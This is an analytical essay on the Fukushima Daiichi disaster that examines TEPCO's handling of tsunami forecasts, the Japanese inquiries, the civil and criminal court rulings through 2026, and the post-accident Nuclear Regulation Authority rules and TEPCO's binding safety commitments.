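The government's committee used milder language than "collusion", concluding that TEPCO had "lacked a sense of urgency and imagination" about large tsunamis. As an example, it described a drill at Fukushima Daiichi in late February 2011, about two weeks before the accident. In the drill's scenario, an earthquake cut off outside power at one unit and the diesel generators failed to start, but they came back after a while. The drill did not cover several units losing power at once, or the generators staying out of service.

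TEPCO and government officials repeatedly described the disaster as "beyond assumptions". The committee pointed out that this can mean either that nobody could have predicted the event with the best available science, or that people knew it was possible but left it out of their planning because they judged it too unlikely to be worth the money. The first sense is partly justified for the earthquake, because seismologists had not foreseen one of magnitude 9 off north-eastern Japan. The committee thought the second sense applied to the tsunami. It is right about TEPCO, which had calculated that a smaller earthquake could cause flooding above ground level.

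Engineers usually assess risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the damage it would do. The committee accepted this for ordinary machines and buildings, but for disasters as destructive as a nuclear accident, it wanted protective measures "regardless of" the probability. It also asked operators to analyse floods, fires and volcanoes with whatever methods they had, without waiting for those methods to mature.

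The demand for analysis with imperfect methods is sensible and answers TEPCO's excuse for waiting. The rule about probability is harder to follow because a higher wave is always possible, so an operator would never know when to stop preparing. The rule also isn't needed to fault TEPCO's conduct. The company's own graph from 2008 indicated that a tsunami above the design height would come about once in 1,000 years, and weighing that probability against the damage, as is ordinarily done, was enough to call for action.

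A third proposal addressed the gap in TEPCO's risk list. The committee wanted officials to imagine themselves and their families living near a plant in the worst case, and to look for weaknesses from that standpoint. It asked operators to do the same. TEPCO's managers had listed risks to the company and left out a meltdown, which they could hardly have done if they had started with the risks to Okuma's residents.

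Foreign reviewers broadly agreed with the Japanese inquiries. The US Congress ordered a study of the accident's lessons for American plants, published as the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Congress did not ask the experts to examine safety culture, but they soon came to see the lack of a strong safety culture in Japan as an important contributing factor. *Operators Must Act On New Safety Information, Says US Fukushima Report* (Dalton, 2014) summarises their overarching lesson, that operators and regulators must seek out new information about hazards and act on it. TEPCO sought such information reasonably well, through its 2008 calculation and its work on the Jogan tsunami, but it did not act on the results.

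The IAEA published its own report in 2015. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, said a major factor in the accident was the widespread assumption in Japan that its nuclear plants were too safe for an accident on this scale. Operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. Amano's view is closer to the government committee's verdict than to the charge of collusion. A shared belief in safety would explain much of the complacency before 2008, but less of what followed, because by then TEPCO's specialists no longer believed the plant was safe from tsunamis and had told their managers why.

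### "Made in Japan"

Kurokawa's opening message to the English edition of the parliamentary report attracted as much attention as the report's findings. Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced its fundamental causes to Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience", reluctance to question authority, "groupism" and insularity. The chairman added that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had been in charge.

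Critics objected that this spread the blame too widely. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who specialises in Japan, argued in the Financial Times that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. The cultural explanation is also hard to reconcile with the body of the report, which names organisations and describes motives that companies in any country have, such as fear of lawsuits, shutdowns and expense.

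The evidence from other plants and from inside TEPCO counts against the cultural explanation too. Japan Atomic Power, which also had Japanese managers, faced the same forecast and fitted waterproof doors. TEPCO's own engineers questioned authority in the June 2008 meeting, but their superiors decided to wait. The Kemeny Commission found that Americans had also confused compliance with safety at Three Mile Island.

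Kurokawa had a reasonable purpose. The commission feared that Japan would dismiss a few executives, rename an agency and carry on as before, and it warned against such "cosmetic solutions". But institutions and incentives explain why new people in the same posts might repeat the mistake, and a parliament can change both by law, which it cannot do with insularity.

### TEPCO's two accounts of itself

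TEPCO's report of June 2012 largely defends the company's conduct. TEPCO wrote that the JSCE method, which it had consistently used, was the only guideline that set out how to assess tsunamis at nuclear plants, and that it had reported the results to the government. It described its higher calculations as voluntary trials based on unsettled hypotheses. It also pointed out, correctly, that the 2011 earthquake matched neither the long-term evaluation nor the Jogan model.

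According to the report, Muto decided to refer the forecast to the JSCE because managers had judged the accepted method conservative and therefore considered the plant safe, and because TEPCO would respond to the forecast once there were clearly established rules.

The first of these reasons assumes that the method was conservative off Fukushima, which the forecast had cast doubt on. The plan to wait for established rules is close to the behaviour that the IAEA's principles were meant to prevent, because it made TEPCO's protection depend on when somebody else finished writing a standard.

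TEPCO conceded that its tsunami estimate had proved insufficient. But it maintained that it "could not imagine" a tsunami higher than that, even though its engineers had calculated one and sketched a wall to keep it out.

The 2012 report also portrays TEPCO as doing more than the rules required. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which operators review one another, had criticised TEPCO's safety culture in 2008. TEPCO responded with seven principles, one of which was to "always maintain a questioning attitude". A follow-up review in 2010 found the company's improvements sufficient. By then TEPCO had held the 15.7-metre estimate for two years without building any defences in response. The reviewers may not have known about the estimate, and their approval shows how easily a company can pass a check on its attitudes while leaving a specific danger unaddressed.

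After criticism of this report, TEPCO set up a task force in September 2012 to find the organisational causes of the accident. The root-cause analysis in the resulting plan of March 2013 lists as one problem that "satisfying laws, standards and guidelines was considered to be sufficient". The whole nuclear organisation, including its top managers, had spent so much effort responding to the regulator's instructions that people tended to think doing so was enough.

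TEPCO explained how the accepted method had contributed. Its safety and design departments did not realise that the method gave no assurance against a tsunami starting off Fukushima, and they paid too little attention to how much the result depended on the choice of earthquake. They designed for the height the tsunami specialists gave them, with little sense of how uncertain it was. Managers also thought the public would accept calculations more readily if they used a learned society's method rather than the company's own. A minority of JSCE members had mentioned the possibility of a larger tsunami, but TEPCO's managers had not considered their view carefully enough.

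The plan also says that managers had treated the capacity factor, the share of its possible output that a plant actually produces, as a leading challenge for the business, and had put a large part of the budget into projects to raise it. They had not given continuous improvement in safety the same priority. As a remedy, TEPCO promised an internal oversight office that would report on nuclear safety directly to the board.

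The 2013 account is the more credible of the two, but TEPCO's admission was not quite as frank as it seems. The plan assigns many of the failures to the "former nuclear power management", defined as the president and the directors concerned with nuclear power before June 2012, so the new managers were mostly criticising their predecessors. They also wrote of a "shortfall" in safety awareness, technical ability and communication. This makes the decision of July 2008 sound like a gap in training, although Muto had the estimate, the engineers' proposals and time to consider them.

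### How far "minimum treated as a ceiling" fits

TEPCO admitted that it had considered compliance sufficient, which comes close to the charge that it treated a minimum as a ceiling. The charge fits best for tsunami height between 2008 and 2011, when TEPCO knew from its own calculations of a higher hazard but kept the accepted height and built no protection against anything much above it. Even here, "stopping safety work" is slightly too strong, because TEPCO continued to study the problem and adjusted the pumps when the accepted method gave 6.1 metres in 2009, although it limited spending on the plant to what the accepted height required.

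The nuclear industry helped shape the minimum standards that TEPCO relied on. According to the Investigation Committee, the nuclear operators themselves had asked the JSCE to compile the tsunami method. Industry employees then helped to write it, and the utilities lobbied against a compulsory standard for severe accidents. The phrase "reliance on minimum safety standards" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that an outside authority set the standards and TEPCO passively obeyed. Changing only TEPCO's attitude towards going beyond the minimum would leave it just as free to influence the next standard.

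For earthquakes, TEPCO missed the backcheck deadline and had not even reached the minimum. The better description is a requirement that nobody enforced.

The phrase "reliance on minimum safety standards" fits the voluntary measures against severe accidents least of all. The equipment the operators chose for themselves was weaker than the equipment the regulations required, which suggests that the rules were not what held them back. The Diet commission judged the voluntary measures practically ineffective. That is a little harsh, since TEPCO reports that they worked at Units 5 and 6 and at Fukushima Daini, where some electricity survived. But they failed at the four units that lost their power, and severe-accident measures are meant for such conditions.

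## Whether following the standard was a defence in court, 2012 to 2026

The inquiries could criticise TEPCO without deciding whether anyone had broken the law, but Japanese courts had to decide that. The cases raised four separate legal questions. The tsunami height that NISA had accepted was important to some of these questions and irrelevant to others.

| Area of law | What the court had to decide | Outcome |
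|---|---|---|
| Nuclear compensation | Whether the accident caused the claimant's loss | TEPCO pays |
| State liability | Whether the state unlawfully failed to regulate, and whether regulation would have prevented the accident | State not liable (2022) |
| Criminal law | Whether executives' negligence caused deaths and injuries | Acquittals final (2025) |
| Company law | Whether directors breached their duty of care to TEPCO and so caused its losses | 13.3 trillion yen awarded (2022), reversed on appeal (2025) |

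### Liability without fault

Evacuees who sued TEPCO did not need to prove that its sea defences were too low, because the Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage makes a reactor's operator liable for the damage it causes, whether or not it was careless. Claimants only have to show that the accident caused them a loss, and how large it was. In the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking restoration, etc* (2022), a ruling on four evacuees' suits, Justice Hiroyuki Kanno explained that the Act works this way because victims may find negligence hard to prove. The Act also requires operators to set aside 120 billion yen per site, through insurance or a deposit, and provides for state help above that. By 2022 the state had given TEPCO about 10 trillion yen in financial assistance.

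TEPCO's only possible escape from liability was the Act's exemption for operators when an "abnormally large natural disaster" causes the damage. According to Suzuki in *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the closing chapter of the private ten-year review, using this exemption was discussed after the earthquake, but TEPCO ended up taking responsibility. The Supreme Court settled the company's liability for the first time in March 2022. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International puts the damages in the four suits at just over 1.4 billion yen for some 3,700 people, or about 380,000 yen each.

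This part of Japanese law is the closest to the IAEA's principle of prime responsibility, since a regulator's approval does not reduce what the operator owes. But being liable under it does not show that the operator was at fault, because a company that had built a 20-metre wall and still flooded would owe its neighbours the same compensation as one that had built nothing.

### Why the state did not have to pay

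The evacuees also sued the state, and for that they did have to show fault. They argued that the METI minister should have used the Electricity Business Act to order TEPCO to protect the plant against the tsunami that the long-term evaluation implied. By Nuclear Engineering International's count, 12 of the 23 lower-court rulings held both the state and TEPCO negligent, and the other 11 ordered only TEPCO to pay.

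In one case the accepted method worked almost directly as a defence. The Tokyo High Court held in January 2021 that the state could not have foreseen the tsunami, because the long-term evaluation did not fit the findings that the JSCE had published in the same year as the evaluation, according to Jiji Press' *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021). The evaluation could hardly have fitted those findings, since it warned of earthquakes on a stretch of the trench where the JSCE had assumed none.

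On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state, three to one, without deciding whether anyone could have foreseen the tsunami. The majority asked only whether an order from the minister would have prevented the accident. Before 2011, they reasoned, Japanese plants kept tsunamis out with walls and breakwaters, so TEPCO would probably have built a wall to stop the wave it had calculated in 2008. In that calculation, water came over the south-east side of the site and was at most about 2.6 metres deep near the main buildings. The real flood also came from the east and was up to 5.5 metres deep there, so a wall designed for the smaller wave would probably not have kept it out.

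This reasoning benefits the state because the actual wave was bigger than the forecast one it had ignored. Justice Koichi Kusano, who voted with the majority, addressed this problem by asking what the forecast earthquake would have done to an unprotected plant. He concluded that it would probably not have melted the cores, because the weaker shaking would have left the outside power lines working and the shallower flood would have spared much of the electrical equipment. Kusano admitted that this depended on luck, such as Unit 3 happening to draw its power through Unit 2 that day, and wrote that it filled him "with horror".

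His conclusion is fragile. In the shareholders' case three years later, the Tokyo High Court found that a wave reaching only about a metre above the ground at Units 1 to 4 could have knocked out all their power, even if the outside lines had survived.

Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. His opinion runs to 29 pages and the majority's to six, according to *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* by Fukutake, who is a lawyer for some of the evacuees and so hardly neutral. Miura argued that the law gave the minister this power so that operators would guard against even extremely rare disasters, as promptly as possible and using the latest knowledge. He considered the long-term evaluation sound enough to act on. Plants in Japan and abroad were already using watertight doors and seals, which might have protected the emergency power supply. He would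 have held the state liable together with TEPCO.

Miura also quoted an official commentary on the 1990 safety guide, which required designers to assume conditions at least as severe as any on record. On that reading, past tsunamis were the least a designer could assume, and a height based on the largest of them did not necessarily meet even the regulatory minimum.

Kanno replied that no expert before the accident had seriously argued for protection in addition to a wall. That is hard to accept, because TEPCO's own staff had proposed sealing the buildings and Japan Atomic Power had fitted waterproof doors. Kanno's doubt that such measures would have worked is more reasonable, since nobody has shown that they would have held against 5.5 metres of water. The outcome therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. When the Sendai High Court ruled for evacuees in 2020, it presumed that an order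 would have prevented the accident, because the state had not shown otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption, so the evacuees had to prove that an order would have prevented the accident, which nobody can now test.

Although the court cleared the state, Kanno found it "hard not to feel" that both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to examine the forecast. Toyoshi Fuketa, who chaired the new regulator (the NRA), said on the day of the ruling that accident inquiries had found many problems with the old regulation even though the court had found nothing illegal, the industry association JAIF reported. Some experts complained that the court had cleared the government without going into the major issues, according to a Yomiuri report carried by Stars and Stripes (2022).

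Later courts have followed the precedent. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable. That March the Sendai High Court dismissed another claim against the state and revised the sums TEPCO owed. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court made these two rulings and six others final. The figures in *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), a list from the education ministry (MEXT), add up to 1,904 people in the eight appeals.

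In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of 221 evacuees, who had asked for 2.9 billion, and again cleared the state. Xinhua (2026) reported that the evacuees said they would appeal. Courts that rule only on causation, as the Supreme Court did, don't have to decide whether NISA was right to accept the tsunami height TEPCO assumed.

### The criminal trial

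Citizens filed a criminal complaint in June 2012, public prosecutors declined to charge anyone, and a citizens' review panel voted twice to override them, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an account by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. In February 2016 court-appointed lawyers indicted Tsunehisa Katsumata, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto for professional negligence. The charge covered 44 people who died because of the evacuation and 13 injured in the hydrogen explosions.

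The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the High Court upheld the verdict in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024. The Supreme Court's decision of 5 March 2025 made the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final.

The High Court held that the evidence of danger must match the burden of the precaution the executives were supposed to have taken. The court-appointed lawyers did not claim that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall and other defences in time, and the judges found no sufficient proof that it could, so the only precaution left was to shut the plant down until the defences were ready. A shutdown is a heavy burden for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, so the executives had to have reason to see a realistic possibility of a wave above the 10-metre ground.

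The judges accepted that the long-term evaluation was too important to ignore. But they found that it offered little positive evidence, that the experts who wrote it had rated their confidence low, and that neither the nuclear authorities nor local governments had fully adopted it. The High Court added that the JSCE method had placed no earthquake source off Fukushima. It held that a tsunami height calculated by putting the evaluation's earthquake into that method could not show a realistic danger.

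That last step is weak, because the equations for how a wave travels do not depend on whether a committee listed the earthquake. The Supreme Court had also called the same calculation reasonable in 2022. The 2022 and 2025 rulings do not strictly conflict, because the court first considered what wall TEPCO would have built if the minister had accepted the forecast, and later considered whether the executives had to accept it.

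Masahide Maeda (2025), a professor emeritus of criminal law, defends the acquittal in a commentary for Thomson Reuters. Maeda reads the decision as confirming that a vague sense of danger is not necessarily enough for criminal negligence, and compares the case with a 2005 derailment that killed 106 people. In 2017 the Supreme Court cleared former heads of JR West, the railway involved, which had not fitted an automatic braking system on the curve where the train derailed. The law had not required one there, and most other railways had none on their curves either. The fact that JR West had followed the rules and the industry's custom thus helped to show that its managers had no special reason for alarm.

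The comparison helps TEPCO's executives less than it seems to, because nobody at JR West had identified that curve as more dangerous than others, but Muto had a calculation made for his own plant.

Kusano sat on this case too and agreed with the acquittal. But he wrote separately that TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the state, and had neglected it for more than two years and ten months. In his view, the minister, once informed, could order the plant to meet the technical standards, whether or not the executives had the courage to act. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until it complied, so all four reactors on the low ground might have been shut down when the wave came. Kusano thought prosecutors might have charged the failure to report as negligence, but they had not.

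This accusation is more promising than the one the court heard, because sending a report takes almost no effort and requires no certainty about the earthquake. Its weakness is that NISA might not have acted on the report. Kusano cautioned that the state might not have issued the order, and when NISA saw TEPCO's estimate for the Jogan tsunami in 2009, it ordered no defences.

The acquittal establishes only that the prosecution failed to prove that these men had a duty to shut the plant down. That counts against the harshest version, in which managers knew that a great wave was coming and gambled on the date. It does not show that TEPCO handled the forecast well, because the judges never had to decide whether a careful operator would have moved its batteries or informed NISA. Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for TEPCO's shareholders, lists seven civil judgments from 2017 to 2021 that, in his account,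 found the company seriously at fault on the same evidence. Kaido is not neutral, and civil courts require less proof, but his list shows that judges could read that evidence very differently when no defendant faced prison.

### Thirteen trillion yen

Japanese company law makes directors compensate their company for losses they cause by neglecting their duties. If the company does not sue, its shareholders can do so on its behalf, and any money goes to the company. A group of TEPCO shareholders filed such a suit in March 2012.

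In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and the former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen. Of this, 7.0834 trillion was for compensation to victims, 4.6226 trillion for decontamination, and 1.615 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water. The court also found a fifth director in breach of duty, but only from about July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

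The judges, who had visited the plant, held that operators have a duty to society to prevent a nuclear accident even if the possibility is remote, and that the long-term evaluation had "a considerable scientific reliability", The Asahi reported. They therefore found it irrational of Muto to put off defences while the JSCE studied the question. They held Takekuro liable for agreeing to the delay, and Katsumata and Shimizu for not questioning it after hearing in February 2009 that a 14-metre tsunami was possible. This reasoning in effect made the operator's prime responsibility a personal duty of its directors, and following the accepted method did not protect them once they had a credible reason to think its result was too low.

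The Tokyo High Court reversed the award on 6 June 2025, in a judgment available from the Courts of Japan, but it accepted parts of the shareholders' case. The judges agreed that Japanese law gives operators the primary responsibility for the safety of their reactors. They also held that liability did not require the directors to have foreseen a tsunami as large as the one in 2011, because any tsunami higher than the ground at Units 1 to 4 could have led to a severe accident.

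But the judges held that directors, unlike the company, are liable only if they are at fault. The compensation law makes the operator alone liable, even without fault, and the judges refused to extend that rule to individuals. They found that the directors had a "large social responsibility" for the damage but were not legally liable for it.

The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years. The court replied that if the danger had been real enough to require that work, running the reactors until it was finished would have been unacceptable. Any duty would again have been to shut down the reactors. The directors would have needed evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown to everyone affected, including people who cared more about the power supply. TEPCO would also have had to close Fukushima Daini and replace nuclear fuel costing at most 0.6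 yen per kilowatt-hour with fossil fuels costing 6.9 to 11.2 yen.

The judges also did not believe that engineers before 2011 would have relied on watertight buildings alone to keep out water several metres deep. They discounted the precedent at Tokai Daini because they found that Japan Atomic Power had fitted its doors without working out specific design conditions and that the result was not properly watertight.

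The court then considered how others had assessed the forecast, and the accepted standard helped the directors on this point. The JSCE method was the only established one for nuclear plants in Japan, and American regulators had ranked it among the most advanced in the world. Of the 29 members of the subcommittee behind it, 17 worked for power companies, their affiliates or contractors on the research, three worked for the industry's research institute, and nine were academics. The judges saw no evidence that this makeup had biased the discussion. They conceded that the method did not disprove the forecast, but they treated the method as relevant to what the directors could have foreseen.

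The court also counted NISA's lack of objection in the directors' favour. In August 2002, days after the forecast appeared, NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami it implied. A TEPCO employee resisted for about 40 minutes, and the two sides agreed that TEPCO would first ask a member of the earthquake headquarters how the headquarters had reached its view. TEPCO then told NISA that it would deal with the forecast through the JSCE's research on probabilities, and NISA did not object. The court held that this made the danger harder to foresee, whatever NISA's reasons, and left open whether NISA had acted properly.

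The judges drew a similar conclusion from the lack of opposition in 2008, when other utilities and several academics heard of Muto's plan to consult the JSCE. But the judgment records that people at Japan Atomic Power asked one another whether such a delay was acceptable before their company went along with the plan. One academic told TEPCO that it would need positive evidence to ignore the forecast.

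### Who supplies the evidence of danger

None of these courts held that meeting an accepted standard is a defence in itself. They treated the standard as evidence of what a reasonable executive would have believed. That is usually sensible, because a manager who follows the best available method, with the regulator's agreement and no objection from outside experts, has good reason to feel safe.

TEPCO's executives had less reason to rely on the standard, because the industry had helped write the method, and TEPCO itself had persuaded NISA not to demand a calculation in 2002 and long withheld the one it made in 2008. If the duty to foresee a hazard depends on whether others have accepted it, an operator can weaken that duty by persuading them not to accept it or by keeping them uninformed. Executives then get the most protection in the cases where, under the IAEA's principle, operators should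 think for themselves.

Suzuki attributes the acquittal to "homework" regulation, in which the authority sets tasks and a company that completes them has done nothing illegal. This goes further than the judges, who relied on the weakness of the forecast rather than the lack of a rule. Suzuki's reading is still a fair description of the lesson a cautious executive might draw.

There are good arguments for the criminal courts' position. Punishing someone requires more certainty than managing a risk, and judges who know that a disaster happened can easily overrate the warnings. In a 2008 survey that the High Court considered in the shareholders' case, eight seismologists gave an average weight of about one third to the view that tsunami earthquakes strike only where they have struck before. They gave the other two thirds to views on which one could also occur off Fukushima, though part of that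 weight was on smaller ones in the south. That is ample reason for a safety engineer to act, but it would be harsh for a criminal court to convict someone for taking the minority side of a scientific dispute.

The reply is weaker in the shareholders' suit. *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, an essay by the law professor Hamabe supporting the District Court, points out that civil liability requires less proof. Yet the High Court set a threshold much like the one in the criminal trial, because it tied every precaution to a shutdown. Oddly, this means that if a hazard is serious but too uncertain to justify closing the plant, directors have no legal duty to do anything about it, even to fit doors for 33 million yen. Under the principle from the criminal case, that the evidence must match the burden of the precaution, cheap measures should need less evidence. The High Court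 was entitled to doubt that doors would have stopped the flood, but that doubt is a reason to refuse damages and doesn't show that the directors owed no duty.

The District Court's approach also has problems. No four people could pay 13 trillion yen, and the threat of such a sum might drive capable people off the boards of nuclear companies. Hamabe doubts that it would deter directors in general from pursuing profit, and considers the High Court's approach much more dangerous because directors may conclude that nobody will ever hold them to account for neglecting prevention.

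The High Court judges seem to have seen that risk. They wrote that after Fukushima the law should move towards accepting less specific warnings as grounds for a duty to act, and towards holding directors of nuclear companies to a heavier responsibility. They said directors should not wait for seismologists to predict tsunami earthquakes precisely, because such predictions were unlikely to improve much. A director who did today what Muto did in 2008 might therefore lose. But the remark was not necessary to the result and covers only nuclear operators. According to Hamabe, the case was before the Supreme Court by July 2025.

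## Stricter rules and the same temptation in Japan, 2012 to 2026

While the courts were still judging TEPCO's conduct under the old rules, Japan replaced both the rules and the regulator. On 20 June 2012 parliament passed the act that created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which took over from NISA on 19 September. The NRA comes under the Ministry of the Environment instead of METI. According to the NRA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan for 6th Review Meeting* (2013), the prime minister appoints its chairman and four commissioners with parliament's consent, and the chairman appoints the staff. The ministries that promote nuclear power therefore do not choose the people who regulate it, and they have no say in the NRA's budget.

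Although the structure changed, most of the first employees of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) came from NISA and other old bodies, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2025). To loosen the old ties, after a five-year transition the act barred them from moving to any body in charge of using nuclear energy. The 2013 report describes this "no-return rule" as a flat ban, whereas the 2025 report mentions only that the government takes conflicts of interest into consideration. The NRA is more open than NISA, which kept no records of its instructions on tsunamis. It broadcasts its meetings, and since April 2019 it has posted transcripts of its interviews with operators.

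### New rules for old plants

The new requirements for power reactors took effect on 8 July 2013. They made measures against severe accidents compulsory, so operators must now be able to cool a reactor after the normal systems fail, vent the containment vessel through a filter and prevent hydrogen explosions. Operators must also build a separate facility for use after a terrorist attack such as a deliberate aircraft crash, which the American B.5.b order had addressed years earlier. The rules also apply to plants that already had licences, a practice known as "backfitting" that the utilities had lobbied against in 2010.

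By March 2025 the NRA had received applications for 27 reactors, and 14 had returned to commercial operation. In November 2024 it rejected the application for Unit 2 at Japan Atomic Power's Tsuruga plant because it could not rule out that a fault on the site continued beneath the reactor building. The NRA counted this doubt against the operator, whereas in 2008 TEPCO had treated a similar doubt, about earthquakes off Fukushima, as a reason for more research. The NRA's decision was easier than TEPCO's, though, because refusing to restart an idle reactor costs less than stopping a running one.

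The Diet commission had found that Japanese law did not clearly define operators' responsibilities. By July 2013 the Reactor Regulation Act, which parliament had revised in June 2012, defined them in general terms. Licence holders "shall be responsible for installing equipment or apparatus contributing to the improvement" of safety, for better safety training and for any other measures necessary to prevent disasters. They must do this "while taking into account the latest knowledge on safety". The Nuclear Regulation Authority quoted the same words as current law in September 2025.

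This wording would have made it harder for TEPCO to rely on a 2002 method after its own 2008 calculation. The company could still have argued that an estimate it could not verify was not yet knowledge. The clause also does not say plainly, as the IAEA's Requirement 6 does, that compliance does not relieve the operator of its responsibility. If a company defies an order to correct a breach of the technical standards, the NRA can suspend its operations for up to a year or revoke its permit. A failure to take "any other necessary measures" would be much harder to prove than a breach of those standards.

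In January 2016 the IAEA reviewed the NRA for the first time, sending 17 experts for 12 days. They found it independent and transparent, Claims Journal reported, but urged it to improve its inspectors' competence. They also wanted the government to amend the law on inspections, which had hardly changed since the accident. Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who led the team, said the rules did not let inspectors move freely around a plant or respond quickly to a problem. An IAEA mission had raised the same issue in 2007, and Japan had not acted on it. The NRA has since introduced a new inspection programme, which a later NRA report lists as fully in operation. But in its early years the NRA had strict standards and limited means of finding problems itself, so it probably depended heavily on what operators submitted.

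### A binding promise from TEPCO

TEPCO applied in September 2013 to restart Units 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its seven-reactor plant on the Sea of Japan. World Nuclear News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant passes restart review* put the gain from running both units at about 100 billion yen a year. Because TEPCO had caused the Fukushima accident, the NRA also examined whether the company was fit to run a reactor.

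On 10 July 2017 the commissioners presented TEPCO's new managers with seven points and asked for a written answer. Two concerned the decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi and its cost, and a third covered any reorganisation that changed who was responsible for safety. The other four closely match what went wrong in 2008: TEPCO had to put safety before economics, act on risks that were still uncertain, treat the standards as a bare minimum and improve on them, and make sure dissenting views from different departments influenced safety decisions.

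TEPCO's president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa, replied on 25 August in *本年7月10日の原子力規制委員会との意見交換に関する回答* (2017). He admitted that TEPCO had judged a tsunami above its design height unlikely when too little was known about tsunamis, and had neglected to strengthen its defences. His reply is much franker than the company's 2012 report.

The NRA wanted the promises to bind future presidents as well, so it asked TEPCO to write them into the plant's operational safety programme, which every operator must by law follow once the NRA has approved it. Kobayakawa agreed on 20 September, The Japan Times (2017) reported. The NRA granted the main permit that December. It found, in reasons its secretariat later reproduced, that TEPCO was giving up the complacent attitude that following the regulations was enough.

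TEPCO's draft of the binding text, submitted in March 2020, gives some reason to doubt that finding. The table below paraphrases the Japanese wording of three of the promises.

| What the NRA asked for in 2017 | TEPCO's draft, March 2020 | Text in force, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Put safety before economics | Will not neglect safety to give priority to economics | Will make assured safety a precondition for running the plant, whatever the economic factors |
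| Act on risks even while they are uncertain | Will learn from experience and technical progress worldwide and keep reducing risk | Will act to reduce risks even while they are uncertain |
| Treat compliance as a minimum and improve on it | Will keep improving through ideas from site staff and lessons from other organisations | Will not stop at compliance but will improve safety further on its own initiative |

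The draft left out the duty to act on uncertain risks and the duty to go beyond the standards. In May 2020 the NRA's secretariat told the commissioners that it was not clear the text bound TEPCO to its promises, and proposed asking the company to reconsider the wording. TEPCO agreed that breaking a promise should count as a breach of the programme, but argued that its activities would change over time and were hard to set out in specific clauses. That is a fair point about activities, but it does not explain why the draft omitted the two duties. The NRA accepted a revised programme on 23 September 2020, and its chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, told reporters that day that the review had not taken especially long.

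The text in force in 2023 also requires the president to learn of serious risks quickly, put safety first when deciding how to respond, and promptly publish the decision. Under those rules, a president in 2008 would have had to announce the 15.7-metre calculation or be ready to defend the view that it was not a serious risk. Violating the programme can bring the same penalties as violating an NRA order.

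It is harder to say what would break the promise to exceed the standards. In August 2023 TEPCO gave the NRA a list of evidence that it was keeping its word, with 24 entries under voluntary improvement. They include a contest for safety ideas, probabilistic risk assessment, outside reviews and emergency drills. These are worthwhile, but the evidence consists largely of manuals, minutes and training records. An inspector can easily check whether a meeting took place, but not whether managers would spend money in response to an alarming but uncertain estimate. An entry under uncertain risks comes closer to showing whether they would. When a Cabinet Office panel modelled giant earthquakes along the Japan and Chishima trenches, staff reported the tsunami risk to the president and TEPCO published its response.

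Meanwhile, TEPCO was failing to meet the minimum requirements despite its binding promise to exceed them. From 2020, a series of lapses in protecting nuclear material at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa came to light, and in April 2021 the NRA prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there. JAIF reported that the order made it practically impossible to run the reactors. It was still in force in late 2023, when the NRA was reconsidering its 2017 judgement of the company's fitness. Unlike NISA, which had let the backcheck deadline slip for years, the NRA enforced the minimum.

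Unit 6 started up on 21 January 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026). It was the first TEPCO reactor to run since the aftermath of the accident. Adnkronos' *(Update) Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs* reported that technical problems delayed commercial operation by about 50 days. Dalton's *Japan's Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline* (2026) reported that commercial operation began on 16 April, and TEPCO plans to run the reactor until an inspection in April 2027.

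TEPCO has until September 2029 to complete its anti-terrorism measures at Unit 6, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. The reactor is therefore running, with the regulator's permission, before it meets every new requirement. TEPCO has put off restarting Unit 7 until 2029 or 2030, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (2026) reports. It had not decided the future of the other five reactors when Unit 6 restarted, but had indicated that it might scrap Units 1 and 2.

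### The "homework" criticism

Okuyama recalls that the private commission of 2012 thought the old system had let power companies excuse themselves by saying things like "we kept the standards the government told us". Suzuki, in the same ten-year review, argues that the new rules still allow this excuse. Under what Suzuki calls "homework" regulation, everyone treats completing the regulator's tasks as proof of safety. Suzuki takes the term from Tsuyoshi Shiina, who had worked in the Diet commission's secretariat.

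Suzuki's most serious objection is that this makes the regulator responsible for identifying every hazard. If the NRA overlooks one, no operator has a task that covers it, and the public trusts the plant anyway. Suzuki calls this trust a new "safety myth". He also thinks the rules cost too much, and quotes George Apostolakis, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said that the NRA was "really killing the industry". Both complaints can be true, because a long list of expensive tasks can still omit an important one. But utilities also objected to the cost of compulsory measures before 2011, so the complaint about cost needs more evidence than the one about overlooked hazards.

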